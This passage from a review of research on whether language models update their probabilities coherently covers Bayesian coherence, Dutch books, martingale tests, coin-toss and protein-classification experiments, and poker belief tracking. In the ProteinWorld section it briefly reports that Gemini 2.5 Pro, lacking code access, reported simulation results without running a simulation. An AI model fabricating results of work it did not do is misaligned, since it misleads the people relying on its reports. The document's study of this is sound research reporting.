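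Models that update coherently in a single exchange may become less coherent over a longer interaction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the BCC to games in which players have incomplete information. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did, but the updates got worse as the games went on.

### When the computed posterior beats the stated one

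A model's stated posterior can disagree with the one computed from its other answers. Two studies tested which is closer to the truth and reached opposite results.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, used records of real patients, some with diabetes. They split each patient's measurements at random into two groups. They gave the model the first group, for example the number of pregnancies and the glucose level, and asked it to answer T for diabetic or F for not diabetic. The probability of T was the prior. In the next turn, they gave it the remaining measurements and asked again, which gave the posterior. They also elicited how probable the new measurements were for a patient with diabetes and for one without, and used these likelihoods to compute the posterior that Bayes' rule requires.

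Among seven models from 2024 and 2025, the average squared distance between the stated and computed posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six (Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). A value of 0.06 corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points, and 0.25 to a gap of 50 points. Squaring removes the sign, so these distances don't distinguish overreaction from underreaction.

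Pal and colleagues then compared the probabilities with the actual diagnoses. For every model except GPT-4o, the stated posterior predicted the diagnosis worse than the computed posterior did. It also predicted worse than the prior, so these six models would have predicted better by ignoring half of the measurements.

The answer format may be partly responsible. A model that estimates a 60% chance of diabetes but has to pick one letter could reasonably put nearly all its probability on T. If the true chance given all the measurements is 60%, keeping a prior of 50% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, while moving to 95% gives a worse 0.36, even though the move is in the right direction. The priors came from the same format, so this explanation only works if the extra measurements made the models put more of their probability on one letter. Pal and colleagues also asked for written probabilities,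 but the models often refused to give them.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They treat a model as a rule that turns a prior and some evidence into a posterior, and they measure the information processing gap, which is how far the model's update deviates from the Bayesian one. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), this measure compares the model's posterior over four fixed hypotheses with the product of the priors and likelihoods that the model itself gave. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two probability distributions, which is zero only when they are identical.

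Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to update its beliefs on evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian computation, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. Apple's summary of the study calls the exact updates "optimal information processing", but they are optimal only relative to the likelihoods used to compute them.

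Breaking Bayes' rule can improve a forecast when the model overstates the strength of the evidence. For example, a model might start at 50% and state that some evidence is 20 times as probable if the claim is true than if it is false, when the correct factor is 3. Applying Bayes' rule to the stated factor gives 95%, but the correct posterior is 75%. If the model instead updates as though the factor were the square root of 20, about 4.5, it gets 82%. Its expected Brier score is then 0.19, which is better than the 0.23 from the exact computation. If the factor of 20 had been correct, the smaller update would have made the forecast worse.

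Likelihoods can also mislead when each is accurate on its own. If three reports would each multiply the odds by 4 but all copy one source, combining them as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 64. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 98%, when the correct answer is 80%. A model that reads the three reports together and answers 85% is much closer, although its answer violates Bayes' rule as applied to its separate likelihoods.

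*Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024), a theoretical paper, describes a family of rules that includes this kind of discounting. In log-odds, and for two hypotheses, they take the form:

posterior log-odds = α × prior log-odds + β × weight of evidence

Bayes' rule has α = β = 1. A β below 1 means the evidence counts for less than its stated weight. According to the paper, a behavioural economist would class that as an error, while some statisticians recommend it as protection against a misspecified model. The low gradients that Imran and colleagues found correspond roughly to a β below 1, so they could be a sensible discount, but that experiment did not test this.

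The results of Pal and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues are therefore compatible. Incoherence means that at least one of the model's probabilities is wrong, and which posterior is more accurate depends on whether the likelihoods or the direct answer is worse. In the diabetes experiment, the computed posterior was more accurate than the direct answer, but the direct answer was less accurate than the prior.

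Filbry and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions fits this account. The model had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers, and after each answer it judged how compatible each candidate was with everything learned so far. These judgments were compared with exact updates computed from the model's own likelihoods for each question. Exact updates should do well here because the likelihoods are easy to judge; almost any model can correctly answer whether a given animal swims. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models, including Phi-4 from 2024 and Gemma 4 31B from 2026, ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the correct animal than the exact updater did. Some of that gap comes from differences in the questions asked, because the exact updater also chose its own.

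Reasoning narrowed the gap for all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B's updates became mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. Most of the incoherence in the other experiments comes from answers given without reasoning, so those experiments probably understate what current models can do when they reason.

### Relevant, misleading and irrelevant evidence

A weaker form of the test checks only the direction of the update. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o by adding different passages to questions with known answers. On science questions, average written confidence and accuracy were as follows:

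| Passage shown with the question | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5-turbo: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| About half of the correct explanation | 93% | 77% | 95% | 82% |
| Correct explanation plus sentences that contradict it | 95% | 85% | 98% | 91% |
| Correct answer from a guess or vague memory | 84% | 85% | 90% | 88% |
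| Misleading explanation | 83% | 57% | 88% | 68% |
| Explanation of something else | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |

Correct explanations raised confidence in every combination of model, dataset and method that Kim and colleagues tried. Adding contradictory sentences to a correct explanation hardly changed either model's confidence or accuracy. The models may have recognised the added sentences as false, which would be good judgement, or they may have overlooked them.

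The failure is clearer when the passage presents its answer as a guess or vague memory. GPT-3.5-turbo's written confidence was slightly lower than without a passage, as would be appropriate for a poor source, but its accuracy rose by 18 points. The model was using the passage's answer far more than its written confidence indicated. Relying on the guesses improved accuracy here because they were all correct, but if a model relies on a guess without becoming more confident, its written confidence doesn't reflect the guess's influence.

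Irrelevant passages lowered confidence more than misleading ones did on these questions. This seems backwards, because Bayes' rule requires no change in confidence for evidence that has no bearing on the answer. However, the irrelevant passages distracted GPT-3.5-turbo, and its confidence reflected that: accuracy and confidence both fell by 14 points. With the misleading explanation, accuracy fell by 10 points but confidence by only 2, which is more dangerous for a user.

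Kim and colleagues also varied the quality of the evidence supporting the correct answer, in comparisons such as a reputable source with an anonymous post, or recent findings with older ones. Written confidence was higher with the stronger version in every comparison, but accuracy did not always improve. Recency is a doubtful measure of strength, because an old result may have survived many attempts to refute it.

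### Dutch books

A model's probabilities can be incoherent before any new evidence arrives. The classic demonstration is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by a person's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Filbry and colleagues give the example of two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Someone who gives them probabilities of 60% and 50% should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the first occurs, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the second occurs. Together the tickets cost 1.10 and always pay back 1, so the buyer loses 0.10 either way.

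Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasts of future events by Qwen 2.5 32B (2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Gemma 4 31B (2026). They tested whether the forecasts followed three rules, using ten scenarios for each rule. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100%, two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, and a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with reviewers than at least 90%.

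When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. Violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma when all the related questions were asked in one conversation. These rates don't measure the size of the mismatches, because even a small mismatch allows a Dutch book. Answers of 61% and 60% to the same question count as a violation, just as answers of 90% and 10% do.

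Filbry and colleagues conclude from the drop within one conversation that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs that carries over between conversations. Another possible explanation is that a model that can see its earlier answers makes the next one fit them. Under either explanation, part of the incoherence in update tests may be ordinary disagreement between conversations. Imran and colleagues used a separate instance of the model for each probability, which keeps a model from adjusting its posterior to match its other answers but also exposes this disagreement.

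### The expected posterior must equal the prior

If a person expects a test result to raise their confidence on average, they should already be more confident. Coherence therefore also requires a model's prior to equal the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is. A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a martingale.

In the diabetes example, the prior is 30% and the probability of a high reading is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 56.25% after a high reading and 17.65% after a normal one. The average of these posteriors, weighted by the probability of each reading, is 0.32 × 56.25% + 0.68 × 17.65% = 30%, the same as the prior. A model that answers 80% after a high reading and 17.65% after a normal one has an average posterior of 37.6%. This is nearly 8 points above the prior, an average rise that could be predicted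 before the test.

The martingale test is more practical than the basic comparison because it doesn't require likelihoods. Researchers can collect many updates and check whether the priors predict them. If high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the model is giving up too much of its prior. The opposite pattern, in which high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, is called entrenchment.

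*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the slope of updates against priors in this way to models searching for the best candidate in biochemical datasets. It added a measure of excess movement, which compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it removes. In the usual version, movement is the sum of squared changes, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). Going from 50% to 80% involves 0.09 of movement and removes 0.09 of uncertainty. Returning to 50% doubles the total movement and restores the original uncertainty, which is a sign of overreaction if it happens regularly.

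Both measures indicated overreaction. In the first step, new data overwrote most of the prior belief, but later updates were better calibrated. One weakness is that another language model inferred the stated beliefs from the written reasoning.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which presents a system for automated scientific discovery, contains one example of the same behaviour. A model with a strong prior read new experimental evidence and gave a probability of 0.51, about what it would have given with no prior. A formal calculation that combined the prior with the evidence gave 0.74. In the rule with two exponents, this behaviour corresponds to an α near zero.

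These findings appear to conflict with the underreaction that Imran and colleagues measured, but the tasks differ greatly. Imran and colleagues took token probabilities from pre-trained models given a sentence about someone's tastes. The other two studies gave models scientific data, and *AutoDiscovery* suggests that training to follow instructions may teach a model to rely on the material it is given. No study described here runs both tests on the same model and the same evidence, so it remains unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

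Some martingale tests don't involve outside evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation. The model's own answers contain no new information about the world, so its probabilities shouldn't drift in any predictable direction. They drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Showing the model five of its independently drawn answers at the start removed most of the drift. The paper draws a milder conclusion than Falck and colleagues (2024), who found violations in artificial tasks such as number generation and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

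The order of the evidence can cause violations too. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, systematically fail the martingale test when the order of the data carries no information. Filbry and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders. Someone who shows a model the same five studies in two different orders may therefore get two different posteriors, at least one of which is wrong.

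### The wording of the evidence and the format of the answer

All these tests assume that a model has one posterior for a given piece of evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* shows how much the posterior depends on how the evidence is presented. It used short everyday scenes, each with a statement about the scene and a new sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. For example, if people are carrying umbrellas and the ground is wet, it has probably rained, but rain is less likely if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The paper introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

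In all 15 combinations of model and settings, the model's probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, attributing the sentence to "someone" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points. For gpt-6.1-sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, the average movement fell from 25 points to 20. It is reasonable to give anonymous hearsay less weight, but the study doesn't estimate how much less, because its materials specify only the direction in which the probability should move.

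However, the discount depended on whether the hearsay supported or opposed the statement. With gpt-6.1-sol, opposing hearsay lost a third of its effect (from 25 points to 17), while supporting hearsay lost only a tenth (from 26 to 23). OLMo-2-7B, a small model from 2024, showed nearly the reverse, with supporting sentences losing two thirds of their effect and opposing ones losing none. If a source is simply less reliable, its reports should lose strength in both directions, so the asymmetry is hard to defend as a judgement about sources. The comparison was not planned in advance and is reported as exploratory.

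For the small models, the answer format mattered more than the source. Models gave either one probability or five weighted estimates, which were then averaged. Averaging reduced the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95%, from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2-7B and from 25% to 14% for gpt-6.1-sol. It also shrank the updates, from 20 points to 6 for OLMo and from 19 to 11 for Qwen3-8B, but by only 2.5 points for gpt-6.1-sol. OLMo can therefore appear to react strongly or hardly at all to the same sentence, depending on the answer format.

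Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, found a regular pattern despite this variation. They collected models' probabilities for candidate answers to 4,975 reasoning problems, before and after showing the models outside evidence such as a verifier's scores. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. An answer's log-probability after the evidence was roughly a constant times the sum of its earlier log-probability and the log of its evidence score. This formula explained about 76% of the variation in the later log-probabilities on average.

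The multiple would be 1 if the model were a Bayesian updater and the score measured the likelihood correctly. In practice, it changed with the prompt, how the evidence score was constructed and how the probabilities were read, so Farmer and colleagues describe it as a property of the setting, not of the model. The good fit is also less impressive than it looks. The formula includes the earlier probabilities, so a model that ignored the evidence and repeated its first answer would also fit fairly well if the scores differed little between candidates.

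### What coherence leaves open

A model can pass every test in this section and still judge evidence badly. For example, a model might assign people born under Scorpio three times the probability of diabetes that it assigns others. If it changes its odds by the corresponding factor whenever it is given a patient's star sign, its prior, likelihoods and posterior are perfectly consistent. A model that treats all evidence as worthless and never changes its probabilities is also consistent. Their consistency could even make such errors more persuasive.

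Failing a test doesn't show that the stated probabilities are meaningless. Yamin and colleagues, who ran a version of the martingale test, point out that someone can sincerely hold and act on beliefs that don't form a consistent probability distribution. For much the same reason, Pal and colleagues separately tested whether models bet in line with their stated beliefs.

In the diabetes example, the model updated by 9.7 dB, but its own likelihoods implied an update of 4.8 dB. Judging which figure is more accurate requires a likelihood ratio from outside the model. That ratio can come from a problem whose probabilities are known exactly, or from counts of how often high readings occur in patients with and without diabetes.

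## Experiments in which the correct update is known exactly

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal prior probability. A head is 1.5 times as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, so each head should multiply the odds that it favours heads by 1.5 (1.8 dB), and each tail should divide them by 1.5. The rules of the task determine these likelihoods, so nobody has to judge them, and a model's update can be compared with the correct one as well as with the model's other answers.

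Psychologists tested people in this way long before language models existed. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) traces its tests to a 1966 experiment by Phillips and Edwards. People watched poker chips being drawn from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours, and after each chip they estimated which bag the chips were coming from.

People doing such tasks tend to confuse how extreme the evidence is with how much of it there is. For the coin above, five heads in five tosses and 15 heads in 25 tosses are equally strong evidence. Both have five more heads than tails, so both multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and raise the probability from 50% to 88%. But five out of five looks more convincing. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) argues that people pay too much attention to the proportion and too little to the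 sample size. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), an earlier report on the same experiments, uses this to explain why people had been too cautious in some studies, where they saw large samples with moderate proportions, and too confident in others, where they judged strong effects in small samples.

### Two beliefs behind one prediction

Now suppose every possible rate of heads for the coin is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is a head is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so the prediction is 0.50 in both cases. One more head moves the first prediction to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only to 22/43, or 0.51.

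A model that answers 0.50 both times may have ignored the number of tosses. To find out, Li and colleagues gave models some initial evidence, added new tosses and measured how much their predictions changed. They tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, from Llama-3.1-8B (2024) to Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.8-27B (both 2026). All nine answered without written reasoning.

They led each model to the same prediction in six ways. Four used text: a written record of the tosses, such as a line of 64 Hs and Ts; a summary of the same tosses, such as "48 H outcomes and 16 T outcomes"; a rate reported by a source with a stated track record; and an instruction to assume a certain rate. The other two changed the model's activations instead of the text it was given.

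Each model then saw the same new tosses, usually sixteen, of which either four or twelve were heads. Li and colleagues fitted its predictions to this equation:

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here p is the model's prediction after the new tosses, π is the proportion of heads in the original evidence, κ is the proportion in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The slope a measures how much the prediction still depends on the original evidence, and S measures how much it depends on the new tosses. With m new tosses, the original evidence is worth

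w = m × a / S

new tosses. Li and colleagues call w the "weight" of the belief, in roughly Keynes's sense of the word and not Good's.

For an ideal reasoner, w is the number of tosses in the original evidence. For example, after 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, with the uniform prior counting as two more, a is 64/82 = 0.78 and S is 16/82 = 0.20, which gives w = 64. A lower w means the model overreacts to new tosses relative to old ones, and a higher w means it underreacts.

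Because w is a ratio, it can be right even when the model's prediction is wrong. If a model's answers moved only half as far as they should in response to both old and new tosses, w would still be 64. Llama-3.1-8B comes close to an extreme case of this. With no initial evidence, its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses moved so little that its prior was equivalent to 887 tosses, compared with 2 for a uniform prior.

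### What 64 tosses are worth

Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses and, separately, for the probability of heads on the next toss. The two answers should be equivalent. The table shows how many tosses would justify the size of each model's update after 64 tosses, so every figure should be 64.

| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
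|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | not readable | not readable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave a written record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, so they all gave old tosses too little influence relative to new ones. They gave a summary the weight of anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses. Larger models did no better, with an average error of a factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the six smaller ones. The figure of 25 for Llama-3.1-8B is unreliable because the model's answer to that question hardly depended on the record.

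The errors don't consistently follow the human pattern. The three smallest models gave a summary of 64 tosses 0.7 to 3.5 times as much weight as a summary of 8, when they should have given it eight times as much. This resembles people's neglect of sample size. But when Li and colleagues asked about the next hundred tosses, Qwen3.8-27B gave the larger summary fifteen times as much weight, which overstates the effect of sample size.

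A more direct comparison avoids the regression. Li and colleagues selected records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to the same next-toss prediction, within two percentage points. They then compared the model's predictions after sixteen new tosses with twelve heads and after sixteen with four heads. An ideal reasoner's predictions would differ by about 10 points. Qwen3-8B's differed by 12 points after a record and 26 after a summary, while Qwen3.8-27B's differed by 11 after a record and 4 after a summary. Of the six models compared, only Qwen3-32B had about the same difference in both cases, and it was close to the correct 10 points. But when the question was about the next hundred tosses, a summary counted for five times as much as a record in that model's predictions.

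When an assistant compresses a long conversation into a summary to save space, the summary can preserve the model's current answer but change how easily later evidence overturns it. The answer can become too easy or too hard to overturn, so a fixed correction won't remove the error.

Some of the figures are averages over very different answers. After a summary and sixteen new tosses, 74% of Qwen3-235B's answers about the next hundred tosses repeated the proportion in the summary, while others combined the two sets of tosses correctly. The 100 in the table therefore doesn't mean the model consistently gives new evidence slightly too little influence. A user who asks once may get an answer that ignores the new evidence altogether.

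A line break can change how strongly a model responds to new evidence. When sixteen new tosses followed a record of 64, Llama-3.1-8B's probability for the next outcome responded to the new tosses with a slope of 0.36 if they were on a separate line and 0.00 if they continued the record's line. The correct slope is 0.20 in both cases.

### What changes when the model counts

Li and colleagues then let three of the models, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B, reason in writing before answering the next-toss question. Without reasoning, these models had updated on 64 tosses as if there had been 17 to 30 when shown a record, and 16 to 107 when shown a summary. (Two of them answered in a slightly different format from the one in the table.) With reasoning, they updated as if there had been 58 to 67 tosses in either form.

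The reasoning text shows that in 94 to 99% of cases after new tosses, the models added the old and new counts and calculated one proportion from the total. Mistakes came mainly from miscounting the record. Qwen3-32B, for example, counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% where the true count gives 42%. After a record of 64 tosses, 64 to 79% of the answers matched the true counts, compared with 94 to 99% after a summary. Counting also took many tokens, with the median answer to a record and new tosses using between 1,926 and 11,149.

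The newest proprietary models did much better than the open models, even with little or no reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, treated them as worth 66 at its lowest reasoning setting, whether it saw a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, treated them as worth 67 to 72 when it saw a record but only 39 to 49 when it saw a summary. These models may do some calculation that their replies don't show, so Li and colleagues can't say why they differ from the open models. Still, the large errors in the table are probably out of date for someone using a current assistant on a problem this simple.

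### Whether models re-read the evidence each time

Li and colleagues propose that the open models store an answer but not how much evidence supports it. In their account, a model returns to the text and makes a new estimate each time it answers, so the quality of its belief depends on what it recovers from the text. This would explain why the layout and the wording of the question matter so much.

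One experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B keeps a running tally of tosses as it reads. The model processed a record of 64 tosses normally, but its access to the first 48 was blocked when it read the new tosses and answered. If it had kept a tally, the last 16 tosses would still have carried the total, and the block should have had little effect. Instead, the record's weight in the model's answer fell from the equivalent of 14.4 tosses to 4.2. This is good evidence against a running tally in that model, but the model is small and treated the 64 tosses as worth only 14.4 even without the block.

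Li and colleagues got a similar result when they copied the activations at the end of a 64-toss record to the end of an 8-toss record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record was then worth 1.8 to 2.1 tosses, about the same as in a control (2.0) and far below the long record's 21. So the amount of evidence does not appear to be stored at the end of the record.

The steering experiments fit the re-reading account less well. Li and colleagues added a vector to the model's activations that imitated the effect of a record with more heads or more tails. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this changed the prediction as a real record would, but sixteen new tosses removed most of the change. At most 12% of it survived in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. An equally long passage about a library did not remove it. The re-reading account predicts this, since the vector adds no text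 for the model to re-read. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, 34 to 61% of the change survived, more than the 29% for a real record. This may be because three quarters of that model's layers carry a compressed state forward instead of looking back at earlier text, but the model is also newer than the other two.

Li and colleagues also wrote down seven predictions before running three of the larger models. Eight of the fourteen checks they could carry out succeeded. The predictions that the route and the question would affect a belief's worth passed five of six checks, while the more specific predictions passed three of eight.

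The reasoning experiment supports the account less than it seems to. It shows that a model can use counts it has written out, but the models still misjudged the strength of the evidence in a summary, which already states the counts. A model therefore has to calculate with the counts as well as have them available to re-read, and it often skips the calculation when it answers directly.

### From a hidden cause to a prediction

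Evidence often matters because it reveals something hidden that affects what happens next. For example, a person's ratings of several films show what they like, which helps predict how they will rate another. BayesBench tests whether models can both infer the hidden factor and use it to make predictions. (*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, from 2025, uses the same name for a different benchmark, about combining several sources of information.) Samanta and colleagues tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, all from 2024 and with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on three kinds of task.

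In the simplest experiment, models estimated how often a coin lands heads from 100 tosses that arrived one at a time. All the models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished better between coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. But the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

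The way the question was asked may explain part of the overshooting, as with the one-letter diagnoses in the diabetes experiment. Samanta and colleagues asked the model to predict the next flip and took the token probability of heads as its estimate, so a model that had correctly inferred that a coin lands heads 75% of the time could still put nearly all its probability on heads.

The second task adds a hidden cause, the viewer's type. Each model read descriptions of four types of film viewer, saw 50 ratings by a new viewer, and estimated that viewer's type and their rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues removed the titles and genres so the models couldn't rely on knowing the films. The table gives the distance between each model's probabilities and the exact Bayesian ones, from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

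| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type, but their rating probabilities were further from the exact ones. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use what they infer. Telling a model to assume the type it considered most likely sometimes improved its rating predictions, which supports that conclusion.

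However, the rating distances exaggerate the problem. The exact calculation used the full spread of ratings that each type gives each film, while the models were given only averages. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. A model that gives three stars a probability of 100% has the right average, but its distance is 60. If larger models concentrate their answers more, they will do worse on this measure even when they predict the average rating well.

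The third kind of task adds a speaker whose style affects how the evidence sounds. In one version, a model judges whether someone was at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where the writer may blame or defend themselves. In the other, it judges how urgent a patient's symptoms are, when the patient may exaggerate or play them down. Neither version has an exact posterior, so Samanta and colleagues compared the answers with Reddit verdicts and urgency labels. They also checked whether the judgement stayed the same when the same facts were told in different styles.

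In the disputes, the speaker's style made no clear difference to the final verdicts. But models gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault when they talked to the writer than when they read the same facts without a conversation. The larger models corrected much of this as more facts came in. In the medical cases, models often rated urgent cases as emergencies even when patients described their symptoms accurately, with error rates of 54 to 95% for that category. These results show errors in judgement, but without known likelihoods they can't show how far any single message should have moved the model.

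### Exact updates in an invented science

Filbry and colleagues, whose Twenty Questions experiment used each model's own likelihoods, also built ProteinWorld, a task with an exact answer. It is set in a small invented science with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with made-up names. The model receives the prior probability of each class and the rules that connect classes to experimental results. It then chooses experiments one at a time and gives the probability of each class after every result.

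Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning, all released between 2024 and 2026. After six experiments, each model gave the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal updater did when it chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability.

With reasoning enabled, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many results they were given. Gemma 4 31B identified the correct class as accurately as the ideal updater. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors, and the models often used thousands of tokens to recheck correct answers.

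In a harder version, the likelihoods had no formula and had to be approximated by simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run code, it identified simulation as the method needed but reported simulation results without running one. When it had access to Python, it wrote and ran a suitable simulation and came close to the exact posterior.

These results suggest that models that reason may not share the weakness Samanta and colleagues found. They tested older models and took their answers without a calculation first, while Filbry and colleagues found near-exact updating in newer models that could calculate before answering. However, the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to reasoning.

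### An opponent whose actions are evidence

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, play two-player poker and state its beliefs about the opponent's hand. They compared 1,084 of these beliefs with two calculated posteriors. The card-only posterior is based on which hands are possible given the visible cards. The strategy-aware posterior also uses the opponent's actions as evidence, since a large bet, for example, is more likely with some hands than with others.

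The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the card-only posterior, as if it made little use of the opponent's actions. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%, an error of nearly 10 dB in odds. Most poker hands are poor, and the model seems not to have taken this into account.

The updates were also three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06, so they had little to do with the strength of the evidence. Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, even though the model changed its beliefs a great deal. Shrinking every update would correct the average size but leave the updates almost as uninformative as before.

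The strategy-aware posterior, unlike the card-only calculation, is exact only under a particular assumption about how the opponent plays. Someone who expects more bluffing should treat a large bet as weaker evidence of a good hand, so they can follow Bayes' rule correctly and still reach a different posterior.

### When nobody supplies the likelihoods

The same difficulty appears in the coin experiments when the evidence is a source's report. Suppose a source says that a coin lands heads 25% of the time, and the source's reports have been accurate 95% of the time. Li and colleagues give one way to work out the answer, which is to assume that the source is either exactly right or uninformative. The probability of heads starts at 0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 50%, or 26%. If twelve of the next sixteen tosses are heads, this is about 1,700 times as probable if the source was uninformative as if the rate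 is 25%. The probability that the source was right falls from 95% to about 1%, and the predicted probability of heads rises to 72%.

The answer depends heavily on what an inaccurate report looks like. A source with a 95% track record might err by reporting 25% when the truth is 30%, or by making a number up, and the track record doesn't show which. Of the three models that reasoned in writing, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often worked out how likely the source was to be right. Qwen3.5-122B often combined the reported rate with the tosses, weighting the report by the source's past accuracy, which overlooks that the tosses are also evidence about the source.

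Ordinary evidence usually resembles this report more than a list of tosses. Writing about people, Tversky similarly notes that real-life evidence often can't be separated neatly into how extreme it is and how much of it there is. A clinical trial comes with a sample size, but its likelihood ratio also depends on how often trials of that kind go wrong and how often disappointing ones go unpublished. In the retention case, updating on the analyst's impossible interval is easy once someone has estimated how often analysts garble or invent their figures, whereas a coin-toss experiment provides the probabilities needed for the update.

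## Updates checked against what turned out to be true

Nobody can calculate the exact likelihood ratio of a clinical trial or a news report, but many of the claims they bear on later turn out to be true or false. For example, researchers may learn whether a later experiment supported a hypothesis or whether a patient ended up on a ventilator. With enough of these outcomes, they can test how models update on realistic evidence.

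A single outcome can't show whether an update was the right size, because good evidence sometimes points the wrong way. Researchers need many updates of similar size so that they can count how often the claims turned out to be true.

### The slope β

Igoe and colleagues appear to be the first to test language models in this way. They sorted each model's updates on biological hypotheses into five groups, from most strongly against the hypothesis to most strongly in favour. For each group, they calculated the odds that the hypotheses were true and divided those odds by the odds for the group with updates closest to zero. This ratio, expressed in decibans, measures how much evidence the group's updates actually provided.

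The comparison included only updates that started from similar probabilities. Otherwise, a model could score well by making its biggest upward updates on hypotheses it already considered likely, since those would often be true regardless of how strong the new evidence was.

A plot of what the updates were worth against their stated size is a reliability diagram for updates, and calibrated updates lie on its diagonal. The slope of the best straight line through the origin summarises the plot:

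β = Σxψ / Σx²

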